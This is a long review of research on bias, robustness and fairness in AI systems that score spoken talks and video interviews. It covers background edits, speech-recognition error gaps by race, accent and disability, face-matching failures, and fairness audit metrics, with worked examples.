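An experiment can show directly whether something irrelevant affects a score. The researcher changes one thing in a recording, such as the wall behind the speaker, keeps everything else the same and scores the recording again. The researcher doesn't need to know the speaker's true skill, because changing the wall doesn't change it.

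In 2021, journalists at Bayerischer Rundfunk, Bavaria's public broadcaster, tested software from the Munich start-up Retorio. Its developers said it produced a personality profile from voice, language, gesture and facial expression. *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) explains that the team made several hundred clips in two ways. An actress gave the same answers in the same style while wearing different outfits, and video producers digitally altered recordings of a varied group of other people. The edited recordings are the better test because even a good actress cannot repeat a performance exactly.

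Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports that the software rated the actress less conscientious when she wore glasses and much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf. When the team darkened a video of a Black woman, her agreeableness score fell and her neuroticism score rose. When they added a bookshelf or a picture to the wall behind an Asian man, the software rated him much more conscientious and less neurotic. Changes to the sound had little effect, although the voice was supposed to count.

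Retorio replied that such factors also play a part in a normal job interview. That is probably true, but the software is still wrong if it copies interviewers' mistakes. According to an article quoted on downes.ca, the company's co-founder also said that he did not know the details of the journalists' methods and that the software was meant to assist, not to decide who gets hired. But a recruiter who sees "low conscientiousness" beside a candidate's name will find it hard to ignore.

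The man in the edited clips had not chosen the bookshelf behind him, so a company could not justify scoring his personality on it by arguing that conscientious people may tidy up before they record. For a video presentation, choosing a well-lit spot might be part of the skill, in which case the rubric should include it. In a school, the background will often reflect whether a student has a quiet room at home.

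Journalists at MIT Technology Review found a similar weakness in software from another company, myInterview. Drage and Mackereth (2022) report in *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* that the software's assessment of an applicant's personality changed when the applicant took the test in a different language. This result is harder to interpret than the effect of a changed wall, because people may really behave differently in a second language.

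Both systems predate the wide use of models that take video directly, and current models may be less affected by furniture. None of the studies described here has tested this by editing the background, lighting or clothing in a learner's recording. A developer could do so cheaply, but would also need to score each unedited recording several times to see how much the scores vary without any edit.

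### Changing the words and keeping the idea

The most thorough experiment of this kind with students used typed answers. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a system that scores professional skills such as collaboration and ethical responsibility. Students read or watch a scenario, such as two friends clashing over how to run a group project, and write what they would do. Language models check the answer for relevant features, and a formula fitted to human ratings converts these into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan both work for Acuity Insights, which runs the test.

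They took 545 answers from 318 students, altered them in various ways and scored them again.

| Change to the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
| Sentence added to name the skill being tested | 3.09 |
| Scenario restated | 3.12 |
| Stock phrase added about being respectful and non-judgemental | 3.28 |
| 30% of characters altered at random | 2.98 |
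| 50% of characters altered at random | 1.70 |
| Rewritten at about a third-grade reading level | 2.89 |
| Rewritten at about a first-year university reading level | 3.22 |
| Swapped for an answer to another question on the same skill | 2.38 |
| Swapped for an answer to a question on a different skill | 1.69 |

Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer on average but barely raised the scores the system gave, whereas many older essay-marking programs gave inflated scores to long answers. Spelling errors hardly affected the system's scores until the text was close to unreadable.

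Reading level had a small effect, with the simplest versions scoring a third of a point lower than the most complex. Some of this gap may be deserved, because the simplest versions were shorter and may have lost some content. However, if the language itself caused the gap, students who write simple English would be consistently marked down.

The stock phrase raised the average score by 0.17 points. It also reduced the standard deviation from 1.17 to 1.02, which suggests that weak answers gained more than strong ones, perhaps because the phrase was their only sign of tact. Walsh and Ivan tested only one phrase, but a student could memorise several.

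These are averages, and an average change near zero can hide large changes for individual students. If an edit raised half the students' scores by a point and lowered the other half's by a point, the average would stay the same. A school would therefore want to know how many students' scores changed by a full point.

The results also do not show how the system would handle speech. Speech recognisers get whole words wrong, and replacing "the project was great" with "the project was late" may mislead a model much more than a typing error would. The experiments by Domanti and colleagues started from speech but avoided this problem by using hand-made transcripts.

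### Coaching and gaming

Hickman and colleagues write that nobody knows whether people can fake automated personality scores, but their results suggest how someone might try. All three extraversion models trained on viewers' ratings gave higher scores to people who said more words, spoke more loudly, had more peaks of loudness per second and varied their smiles. An introvert who knew this could try to raise their score by talking longer, louder and faster for two minutes and varying their smiles.

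Some participants in the study by Liff and colleagues were applying for real jobs, so the results reflect ordinary interview preparation, but they do not cover people who have learned what the software rewards. That knowledge tends to spread once a score matters. If everyone learns to add the same phrases, those phrases stop distinguishing good candidates from poor ones, and a correlation measured beforehand no longer applies.

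Students can also get help during the recording. *Who hired this bot*, from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, describes job seekers who use AI teleprompters to get suggested answers during virtual interviews. A student reading from a teleprompter beside the lens could score well on both wording and eye contact. A teacher marking the same video may also be fooled, so comparing human and machine scores would not reveal the problem. Asking the student an unexpected question face to face might reveal it.

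Memorising answers is an easier way to game the scoring. In Walsh and Ivan's experiment, answers scored against a different question about the same skill averaged 2.38, compared with 3.11 when scored against their original question. The lowest possible score is 1, so the mismatched answers kept about two-thirds of their points above the minimum. A student who has prepared one good story about teamwork could probably keep more by adjusting it to the question.

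Coaching can raise a score legitimately by improving the skill being measured, as when a teacher shows students how to tell listeners what comes next and listeners follow the talk more easily. To distinguish this from gaming, a developer could coach one group of students to speak well and another to produce whatever the software counts, then test how much a live audience understood. If both groups' scores rose equally but only the first group's listeners understood more, the score would be unsafe to use for grades.

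### Performing for a machine

People may also change their behaviour without coaching if they believe a machine is judging them. In experiments by Goergen and colleagues (2025), people who thought AI would assess them emphasised their analytical traits and played down intuition and emotion, compared with people who expected a human assessor.

The German trade magazine personalmagazin (2025) describes a related belief among applicants, that AI prefers measurable, structured signals. It suggests that they get this idea from keyword filters, rankings, companies' marketing and advice in online forums. It says the belief is neither right nor wrong in general, since systems differ. An applicant who acts on it may therefore be adapting to a preference the software does not have.

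This could change the skill a learner shows. A student who would have opened a talk to classmates with a funny story about a grandparent might drop it for the webcam and list three facts. The software and a human rater could then agree perfectly that the duller talk deserved a 3, though neither had seen how the student communicates with people. Creativity scores could suffer in the same way if students hold back odd ideas because they expect a computer to mark them as errors.

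None of the studies described here tests whether students recording a school task perform differently when they expect software to score them, though such a test would be simple. A school could tell a random half of the class that a teacher will score their talks and the other half that software will. The teacher and the software would then both score every talk, without the teacher knowing what each student had been told. If students who expected software to score them gave more cautious talks, the score would depend partly on what students believe about machines, and a student who had read advice online might perform quite differently from one who had read none.

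## Recognition errors by race, accent, culture and disability

Software must recognize what a student said and did before it can score a talk. If it makes more mistakes for some groups than others, the scores will probably be biased even if the rubric is fair. A language model that scores only from a transcript cannot check the words against the recording.

### Speech recognition

Researchers measure speech recognition errors by word error rate. They add up the words the software replaced, left out or inserted, and divide by the number of words the person spoke. If a student says 200 words and the software replaces six, leaves out three and inserts one, the rate is 10/200, or 5%. The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025), a review, cites a rate of 111% for some very young children recorded at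 home.

The best-known comparison by race is now out of date. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognisers on interviews with Black and white Americans. The software got 35% of Black speakers' words wrong and 19% of white speakers' (Stanford University, 2020). It got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of Black speakers' samples, compared with under 2% of white speakers'. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary and grammar can't explain it.

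*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) also reports results for old software, from tests of four commercial recognisers in 2022. Sixteen speakers, four from each of four ethnic groups in Washington State, read words in a fixed phrase. Average error rates were 15% for white speakers and 20% to 23% for the other three groups.

The best speech recognisers now get about 2% of words wrong in read speech and 5% to 12% in spontaneous speech, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026). A student who reads from a script should therefore get a more accurate transcript than one who talks freely, although many teachers would prefer the unscripted talk.

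Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, tested five freely available speech recognition models on 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers and found error rates from 28.5% to 56.4%. Current products probably make fewer errors, because the models tested were small or old and more than a third of the utterances were recorded in the 1960s.

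African American English allows speakers to leave out "is" or "are", as in "She happy". Utterances without the verb had recognition error rates 10 to 14 percentage points higher than those that kept it. Reducing the end of a word, as in "tes'" for "test", added about three points at most. Larger or better-trained models made fewer errors overall, but they did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature. The study had no white speakers for comparison, so it can't show how large the racial gap is today.

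By contrast, *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) found no significant effect of race on errors in recognising 83 older adults' voice commands, though the error rate was 14 points higher for the most cognitively impaired group than for the unimpaired group. Short commands are easier to recognise than a talk, and a sample of 83 could miss a modest racial gap.

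Differences between men and women don't follow a consistent pattern. In the 2020 study, the software made the most errors for Black men, but *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) cites a study of four American dialects in which systems did worst for women who spoke minority dialects. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) tested models that transcribe individual speech sounds instead of words. The models had similar error rates for men and women in three collections of recordings, but among American accent groups they made the most errors for Latino and Asian speakers.

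### Accents and children's voices

Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared mainstream American or southern British English with the accent that had the highest error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese speakers of English. Most speakers with an accent would face a smaller gap today, because these figures cover only the worst-served accent in each set and include older systems.

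The gap narrowed reliably over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of those, it was still 10 points for the system that was most accurate for Vietnamese speakers. A newer system can be much worse for one group. On one set of sentences, a 2023 recogniser from Meta had an error rate 65 points higher than an earlier OpenAI system's for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language. A scoring company that changed its recogniser could therefore lower some students' scores without affecting most of the class.

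Gaps can be just as large in other languages. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested 11 dictation systems and found error rates below 5% on several sets of recordings in European languages, but 49% to 62% on Emirati Arabic. Some of the Arabic errors may be acceptable spellings, because Arabic dialects have no standard spelling.

Recognisers also have difficulty with children's speech, partly because developers train most of them on adults. In *KIRA*, a reading test for young children, Dong, Mekkoth and colleagues (2026) tried seven recognisers on 3,027 recordings of children and found error rates from 14% to 38%. Teenagers' error rates are probably lower because their voices are closer to adults'. Disability can raise error rates further. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) found that, among children of similar age, those with higher autism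 severity scores had higher error rates.

### Stuttering, deafness and other speech differences

A transcript of stuttered speech can reasonably include every repetition or only the words the speaker intended. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) tested 11 speech recognisers against both kinds of transcript, using 3,430 clips from interviews with people who stutter. Whisper, a widely used recogniser, got 16% of words wrong against the intended version and 25% against the exact one. The study had no comparison group of fluent speakers, so it can't show how many of those errors were due to stuttering.

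The recogniser that best reproduced every repetition ranked only fifth at producing the intended words. If a scoring system counts repeated words as a lack of fluency, how heavily it penalises a stutter therefore depends partly on which recogniser it uses. Some errors also change the meaning. The recogniser that was most accurate on intended words transcribed "you're a bully" as "you're bullied", and "I had therapy" as "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat". A language model scoring the transcript might detect the second mistake, but the first reads like something a student could have said.

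Speech recognition accuracy varies widely among deaf and hard-of-hearing people. *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026) tested Amazon's Alexa on commands spoken by 20 adults. Alexa made no errors in recognizing the speech of half of them, but could not recognize the speech of two others at all. Error rates for the rest ranged from 0.6% to 31%.

Severity matters just as much in dysarthria, a condition in which weak or poorly controlled muscles impair speech. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) reports that GPT-4o got under 1% of words wrong for mild cases but about 60% for a severe group. A school therefore can't predict from a diagnosis how accurately the software will transcribe a student's speech. It would have to record the student and check the transcript.

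Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants in *EvolveCaptions* (2025) described slowing down and over-articulating so that captioning tools would recognize their speech. A student who did this in a scored talk might get a better transcript but lose marks for pace or natural delivery.

### An invented example of a lost point

Suppose two students give the same two-minute talk on photosynthesis equally well. Each says 260 words, 40 of which are subject terms such as "chlorophyll". The software gets 5% of the first student's words wrong and 20% of the second's, because it handles the second student's accent badly. The students, numbers and scoring formula are invented.

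The system measures fluency as words per minute in the transcript and vocabulary as the number of subject terms. Its formula is −1.9 + 0.03 × words per minute + 0.05 × subject terms.

| | Perfect transcript | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words replaced | 0 | 9 | 26 |
| Words left out | 0 | 4 | 26 |
| Words per minute | 130 | 128 | 117 |
| Subject terms found | 40 | 38 | 28 |
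| Score before rounding | 4.00 | 3.84 | 3.01 |
| Final score | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The second student loses 0.39 points because words missing from the transcript make the talk seem slower, and 0.60 because the software missed 12 subject terms. Feedback might then suggest speaking faster and using more precise vocabulary, though the student needed to do neither. Speaking faster could also make the next transcript worse.

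The effect depends heavily on which words the software gets wrong. If it had recognised all 40 subject terms and made its mistakes on words like "the" and "some", the second student's error rate would still be 20%, but the score would be 3.61, which rounds to 4. An average word error rate therefore doesn't measure how much recognition errors lower a group's scores. A school could measure this by correcting a sample of each group's transcripts by hand and comparing the scores of the original and corrected versions.

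### Faces

In *Watching the watchers*, Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) studied software that supervises remote law exams. Of the 180 American law schools they surveyed, 99 used Examplify, the most popular program. Before the exam, Examplify compared the student's face with an earlier photograph, and it could repeat the check during the exam. The researchers tested its face-matching model on several collections of photographs. The table shows how often the model failed to match two pictures of the same person.

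| Photographs | Black | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government photographs (MORPH-II) | 0.57% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Everyday photographs (LFWA+) | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| Photographs from image searches (VGGFace2) | 20% | 13% | 14% |

Black people had the highest failure rate in the last two collections, but a lower rate than white people in the first. An audit of a single collection could therefore have found bias in either direction. Failure rates also varied much more between collections than between races within any one collection, which suggests that a school should test face software on recordings from its own students' webcams.

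These figures are for matching faces to identities. A scoring system usually needs only to find a face and follow its movements, which is a different task with different errors, though some of the causes may be the same. Matching failed much more often when the lighting changed, and poor light can also keep scoring software from detecting the mouth or eyes. Changes of expression made little difference to matching, but that doesn't show that software can interpret them.

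None of the studies described here compares error rates by skin tone, sex and age for emotion classifiers or for models that take video directly. *Whose Face Is It Anyway* tested expression models on children, but its comparison of posed and natural faces does not show whether the models are less accurate for some children than for others.

Such an audit would also need accurate labels. If the labellers tended to see anger in one group's neutral faces, a model that made the same errors would appear accurate. An audit could avoid part of this problem by checking visible movements, such as raised lip corners, instead of emotions.

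### When the measurement is right

A score can be wrong even when the software measures a cue accurately, because the same behaviour has different causes in different people. The examples in the table are possibilities, and many people in each group won't behave this way.

| What the software correctly detects | How it might interpret this | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Little time looking at the camera | Disengaged or unprepared | The student is blind, finds eye contact uncomfortable because of autism, or learned that looking down shows respect |
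| Few smiles, or smiles on one side only | Cold or unenthusiastic | Facial palsy limits movement |
| Long pauses | Unsure of the material | The student is blocked by a stutter, anxious, or comes from a community where pauses are normal |
| Frequent shifts of posture and gaze | Nervous or distracted | The student has ADHD and concentrates better while moving |
| Large gestures, or hardly any | Overexcited or stiff | The student's family or community gestures more or less than the people who wrote the rubric |

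A better camera won't fix these mistakes. The invented rule for decision-making required focused gaze for a High rating, so a blind student who never faced the lens would get a Medium however good the decision was. More accurate eye tracking would only make the system give that student a Medium more consistently.

Scores can be biased even when a system's error rates are equal across groups. Gaze software might have the same small error for autistic and non-autistic students, and so pass an audit of its measurements, but bias could still arise when the system treats gaze as evidence of confidence or engagement. To detect this bias, researchers would have to compare the scores of autistic and non-autistic students who communicate equally well by some other measure.

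The CARE study suggests that clinicians can sometimes judge communication separately from a stutter. A system that deducts points for every pause would mark down pauses caused by a stutter even when the speaker communicates well.

Comparing each student with their own usual behaviour could help someone with facial palsy, whose smile may be small but recognisable. However, this requires several earlier recordings of the student, and it doesn't show what a change in behaviour means.

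Telling the software about a student's disability has similar limits. It might stop a language-model judge from treating a lack of eye contact as rudeness, but the student would have to disclose private information. The score might also then rely on a different assumption about how the student communicates, even though two autistic students can communicate very differently. When a cue isn't necessary for the skill, leaving it out of the score is simpler than adjusting it for each student.

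### Better data and better recognisers

The simplest way to reduce errors may be to choose a different recogniser. On the children's recordings, Whisper got 38.1% of words wrong, while the best of the seven recognisers got 13.9% wrong without any extra training. Dong and colleagues then trained the best one further on children's speech, which lowered its error rate to 8.8%, a useful improvement but much smaller than the difference between the two recognisers.

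Training on one person's voice can help more. In *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026), a man with a speech disability recorded 765 sentences for training, and the error rate on 100 other sentences fell from 30.4% to 12.4%. A school would need to repeat this for each student, and some students would find recording hundreds of sentences exhausting.

*EvolveCaptions* needed less speech. Twelve deaf and hard-of-hearing people read scripts aloud, a hearing partner marked mistakes in the captions, and the speakers recorded short phrases containing the words the software had missed. After about four and a half minutes of recorded phrases, the median error rate fell from 49.5% to 34.5%, and everyone's rate improved. The software still got about a third of the words wrong for a typical participant, which is too many for scoring vocabulary. The system used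 a small version of Whisper, so a larger one might have started from a lower error rate.

Developers can also train on synthetic speech. *Stuttering-Aware Automatic Speech Recognition for Indonesian Language* (2026) trained Whisper on synthetic stuttered speech, which clearly reduced its errors, particularly on stuttered speech. Adding fluent speech to the training data worsened results on stuttered speech. Real stutters probably vary more than generated ones, so the improvement for actual speakers could be smaller.

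Collecting real data raises consent problems for the people who provide it. In *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal*, the European Disability Forum objects to a 2026 plan to let organisations use sensitive personal data without people's consent to correct bias. It also cites a call from more than 80 children's rights and mental health organisations and experts to exclude children's data. A school could ask for consent, but students may not feel free to refuse if the recordings are part of a graded course.

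### Dropping a channel or changing the task

Removing facial measurements from a score also removes every error they cause. This probably does little harm to an overall communication score, since the comparisons with human ratings suggest that video adds little once a capable language model has processed the words. Autistic speakers might also benefit, since student raters in the study by Sasson and colleagues judged them less favourably than non-autistic speakers in every format except the transcript.

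A transcript-only score can't assess delivery, so a school should describe it as a score for what the student said. Transcription errors can still affect it. In the invented example, dropping measures of pausing and speech rate would remove the second student's 0.39-point loss, but the missing subject terms would still lower the score by 0.60 points.

Video can sometimes improve speech recognition even if it isn't used to judge the speaker. *HI-TransPA* (2025) describes a system that combines sound with detailed lip movements to recognize speech from people with hearing impairments. It made fewer errors than the sound-only systems in the comparison, though it still got 27% of characters wrong. A school could use lip movements to improve the transcript and withhold the video from the scoring model, but it would still have to film the student.

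An alternative task may suit some students better, but the Alexa study suggests that schools shouldn't choose it for them. Participants tried speaking to the device themselves, touching options on a tablet, and having another person repeat their words to the device. Average usability ratings didn't differ significantly, but 45% of participants found touch easiest, 35% found speaking easiest, and 20% found it easiest to have someone repeat their words.

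That study measured ease of use, so it doesn't show whether scores from different methods would be comparable. A typed or signed explanation could be good evidence of how well a student explains an idea. But a typed answer doesn't measure how well a student speaks to an audience, and a live talk to a teacher who knows the student's speech would be a closer substitute.

### Declining to score

Software can also withhold a score when a recording is unclear. The reading test by Dong and colleagues rejects unusable recordings and, in passage reading, leaves a word out of its pronunciation analysis if it detects some, but fewer than 60%, of the word's sounds. This avoids counting a recognition failure as a reading mistake. The researchers haven't reported how often this happens or how many wrong scores it prevents.

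The system has no correct transcript of a student's talk, so it has to rely on signs of error such as the recogniser's low confidence. Those signs can miss an error that makes sense, such as "you're bullied". Developers should therefore test whether low confidence identifies the students whose scores would change if someone corrected the transcript.

Refusing to score badly transcribed samples can also affect some groups more than others. If a system had declined every sample in which the 2020 recognisers got at least half the words wrong, it would have rejected over 20% of Black speakers' samples and under 2% of white speakers'. That would be better than scoring badly wrong transcripts, but only if a person marked the rejected talks promptly. Otherwise, some students would wait days for feedback their classmates received in seconds, or have to record the same talk again for software that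 still couldn't transcribe it accurately.

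## Fairness audits of complete scoring systems

A fairness audit of a complete scoring system compares the final scores, or the decisions people base on them, between different groups of speakers. Error rates for speech or face recognition don't show how the system treats those groups overall.

### Four measures and one example

Suppose ten students in group A and ten in group B each give a talk, and the pass mark is 4 out of 6. Human raters give both groups the same set of scores, and those scores are correct. Two programs also score the talks, and both match the raters exactly for group A but not for group B. The table lists group B's students in the same order in each row.

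| Who scored group B | Scores |
|---|---|
| Human raters | 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 |
| Harsh program | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 |
| Erratic program | 2, 2, 4, 3, 5, 4, 4, 4, 6, 6 |

The standardised mean difference, or Cohen's d, is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups:

d = (mean of A − mean of B) / s

s² = [(n_A − 1)s_A² + (n_B − 1)s_B²] / (n_A + n_B − 2)

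Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of students, and s_A and s_B are the groups' standard deviations. The harsh program's scores average 4.0 for group A and 3.8 for group B, and s is 1.19, so d is 0.17. Researchers often treat a d below 0.2 as small.

The error gap at equal human scores compares only students with the same human score. For each human score, it is the average of (machine score − human score) in group B minus the same average in group A. Group B has four students with a human score of 4, and the harsh program scores two of them one point lower. It does this to nobody in group A, so the gap is −0.5. The erratic program's gap is zero at every human score because it raises as many scores as it lowers.

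The selection-rate ratio is the lower group pass rate divided by the higher one. The harsh program passes five of ten students in group B and seven of ten in group A, so its ratio is 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. Under the four-fifths rule in American hiring, a ratio below 0.80 counts as initial evidence of discrimination.

Bounded group loss limits the average size of the errors in every group, whichever direction they go:

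average of |machine score − human score| in group g ≤ ζ, for every group g

The developer chooses the limit, ζ. With a limit of 0.5, the harsh program passes with an average error of 0.2 in group B, and the erratic program fails with 0.6.

| Measure | To pass | Harsh program | Erratic program | Harsh program, biased raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised mean difference | Below 0.2 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
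| Error gap at a human score of 4 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Selection-rate ratio | At least 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Average error in group B | At most 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |

In the last column, the raters dislike an accent and take a point off the same two students that the harsh program did. The program's scores are unchanged, but they now match the human scores perfectly and pass three of the four tests. The developer could defend the selection-rate ratio by pointing out that the raters also rated group B slightly lower.

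Real systems can also treat groups equally on one measure and unequally on another. In Booth and colleagues' study of mock interviews with 511 college students, software scores for "hireability" correlated about equally well with human ratings for women (0.43) and men (0.44). If an employer had picked the top tenth by human rating, women and men would have been selected at the same rate (a ratio of 1.0). If the employer had used the software's scores, men would have been selected at 0.70 times the rate of women.

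The software also widened the standardised difference between men and women on all seven qualities it scored. For hireability, the difference grew from 0.11 to 0.37. One reason may be that the software's scores ran only from about 3 to 6, while the raters used the whole range from 1 to 7. With a narrower spread, the same gap in points produces a larger standardised difference.

### The ETS study of projected confidence

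In *Multimodal, Multi-Class Bias Mitigation for Predicting Speaker Confidence*, Emerson, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), most of them at ETS, tried to reduce bias while training a model. They used 233 of the webcam videos that Chen and colleagues had collected from online workers. Each video showed a different speaker answering a question about taking the lead at work without being the formal leader. Ten annotators rated each speaker's projected confidence as low, medium or high, and the labelling company combined their ratings using an undisclosed method. The paper gives no figure for how well the annotators agreed.

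The rubric requires "consistent eye gaze toward camera" for a high confidence rating and includes fidgeting, closed posture, hesitation and false starts in its description of low confidence. Even an annotator who applied the rubric perfectly could give a low rating for behaviour that comes from autism, ADHD or a stutter.

The model used nine measurements. Three recorded unusual eye movements, and the other six covered the answer's length, speed, silences, pauses, hesitations and fillers. The model received no information about what the speaker said.

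Five members of the research team also watched the videos and judged each speaker's sex, race, age group and accent. Of the 26 speakers they perceived as having a non-native accent, four had a high confidence rating, compared with 37 of the 207 others, a selection-rate ratio of 0.86. One fewer high rating among the 26 would have lowered the ratio to 0.65. The gap between men and women was larger. The annotators rated 22% of women and 13% of men as highly confident, a ratio of 0.59, so a model that reproduced their ratings perfectly would fail the four-fifths rule.

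To reduce bias, the researchers trained the model with bounded group loss, which sets a limit on each group's average error. The method retrains the model repeatedly, giving more weight to any group whose error exceeds the limit, and combines the resulting models. It requires speakers' group labels during training but not when scoring new speakers. The researchers coded low, medium and high as 0, 1 and 2, and tested limits of 0.25 and 0.5 on ten random splits of the videos, each with 30% of the speakers held out.

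The table shows accuracy before mitigation and with the 0.25 limit. The third column gives the share of each group that the annotators rated medium, which is roughly the accuracy of a program that always outputs "medium".

| Perceived group | Speakers | Always "medium" | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 109 | 61% | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Women | 124 | 62% | 63.8% | 65.8% |
| White | 159 | 58% | 60.7% | 63.3% |
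| Non-white | 74 | 68% | 67.1% | 68.8% |
| Under 35 | 138 | 59% | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| Over 35 | 95 | 65% | 66.8% | 66.3% |
| Native accent | 207 | 60% | 65.8% | 66.6% |
| Non-native accent | 26 | 69% | 62.9% | 65.7% |

Most groups gained a little, and the model's overall accuracy did not fall, which surprised the researchers. The F-measure, which gives more credit for finding the speakers at either end, rose from 0.572 to 0.606 for women and from 0.556 to 0.583 for speakers with non-native accents, but barely changed for men (0.661 to 0.664). Results for speakers over 35 were slightly worse under the 0.25 limit. When the researchers grouped speakers by both sex and race, accuracy rose from 60.8% to 65.0% for non-white women but fell from 75.0% to 73.0% for non-white men.

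These changes are small, and the model is weak. Even after mitigation, it was less accurate for speakers with non-native accents than a program that did not use the video. The published figures are consistent with seven such speakers in each of the ten tests, with 44 of 70 predictions correct before mitigation and 46 after. A difference of two predictions is too small to conclude much from.

The method also missed its target on new speakers, as none of the eight groups in the table had an average error below 0.25. A wrong answer is off by at least one category, so a group with 66% accuracy has an average error of at least 0.34. The looser limit of 0.5 had much less effect, perhaps because the model already met it for most groups.

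Accuracy and the F-measure don't indicate the direction of the errors, so the study doesn't show whether the model rated people with non-native accents as too confident or not confident enough. Because the training treats the annotators' ratings as correct, better mitigation would only make the model apply the gaze-and-fidgeting rubric more evenly.

### Words, voice and picture in mock interviews

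Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, tested what each channel contributes to bias. They recruited 733 people, mostly undergraduates in the later years of their degrees, who each recorded answers to six interview questions. Trained raters, usually four per person, judged how hireable each person seemed. The researchers then selected 262 men and 262 women with almost identical average ratings, so a difference in ratings could not explain any large gap between the software's scores for men and women.

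They first checked how well a model could tell men from women using the measurements from each channel. The result is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be a woman than a randomly chosen man, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then removed the ten measurements that revealed most about sex, and repeated this step until the model did little better than guessing. In each table cell, the first number is from before the removal and the second is from after it.

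| Channel | Telling men from women | Correlation with raters | Correlation for women minus men | Selection-rate ratio, top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.73 → 0.51 | 0.45 → 0.36 | 0.04 → 0.01 | 0.87 → 0.85 |
| Voice | 0.99 → 0.45 | 0.35 → 0.11 | 0.07 → 0.05 | 0.87 → 0.85 |
| Picture | 0.79 → 0.45 | 0.16 → 0.07 | 0.15 → 0.15 | 0.52 → 0.80 |
| All three | 0.98 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.38 | 0.09 → 0.00 | 0.76 → 0.87 |

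Every channel carried information about sex, and voice predicted it almost perfectly, as one would expect from pitch. The picture was the worst channel for scoring by a wide margin, with the lowest correlation with raters, the largest accuracy gap between women and men, and a selection-rate ratio far below the four-fifths threshold. Adding voice and picture to the words raised the correlation with raters by only 0.01 and lowered the selection-rate ratio from 0.87 to 0.76.

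Removing the revealing measurements fixed most of this in the combined system but lowered its correlation with raters from 0.46 to 0.38. It left about two-thirds of the word measurements, 8 of the 125 voice measurements and practically none of the 250 visual ones. Booth and colleagues think this reduced three-channel system offers the best balance. The words-only system with no measurements removed looks at least as good for a school. It has the same selection-rate ratio, a correlation of 0.45 and a small accuracy gap, and it doesn't require filming faces.

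The researchers also tried rescaling every measurement separately for men and women, which American law forbids in hiring. This did little to improve the scores and made speakers' sex easier to detect from their words, raising that figure from 0.73 to 0.99. The probable reason is that a word a speaker did not use gets a different rescaled value for men than for women, which reveals the speaker's sex.

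These results come from counts of words and phrases, and a current language model might pick up more or less about a speaker's sex. The direction of bias may also differ in other systems. In an earlier mock-interview experiment that Booth and colleagues cite, software often rated men substantially higher than women on professional, social and communication skills.

### Interview grading across countries

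Singhania, Unnam and Aggarwal (2020), in *Grading video interviews with fairness considerations*, compared scores by race as well as sex. All three worked for Aspiring Minds, an assessment company. They collected 5,845 short webcam answers from 810 job seekers, about half in India and most of the rest in Britain and the United States. At least five raters from a racially mixed panel of 31 scored each video for positive emotion, confidence and engagement. The software used faces and voices but not words, and its scores correlated with the raters' at 0.65 to 0.68.

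The researchers compared the average error and the average size of error in each group. Nearly all the gaps between groups were below 20% of a standard deviation, their threshold for a small difference. The exception was confidence, where the average error was 0.45 points for Indian candidates and 0.32 for African American candidates, a gap of 23% of a standard deviation.

The software's average confidence score for women differed from the raters' average by 0.12 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation of the software's scores. This exceeds the ETS framework's stricter limit of a tenth for any subgroup. The paper doesn't make clear whether the software scored women higher or lower than the raters did.

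Singhania and colleagues considered a hypothetical employer who rejects the bottom third of candidates. Selection rates for women and for each racial minority were between 90% and 116% of those for men and white candidates, above the 80% that the four-fifths rule requires. But the rule is easier to pass when most candidates are selected. Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed scores with averages 0.3 standard deviations apart. If two-thirds of all candidates pass, the ratio of the groups' selection rates is 0.85, but if only a tenth pass, it falls to 0.59. A scholarship committee that selects only a few applicants therefore couldn't rely on an audit that assumed most would pass.

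The study also gives a reason to question whether filming is necessary. When the researchers shuffled the facial measurements in their chosen confidence model, its correlation with the raters' scores fell by 0.03, compared with 0.26 when they shuffled the voice measurements.

### Viewers' ratings of TED talks

Acharyya, Das and colleagues (2020), in *Detection and Mitigation of Bias in Ted Talk Ratings*, studied ratings from a much larger audience, the viewers of 2,383 talks on the TED website. Viewers could choose up to three of 14 labels for a talk, such as "inspiring" or "confusing". Online workers recorded each speaker's apparent race and sex. In the viewers' ratings, selection-rate ratios were far from 1 for most labels, both between white and other speakers and between men and everyone else.

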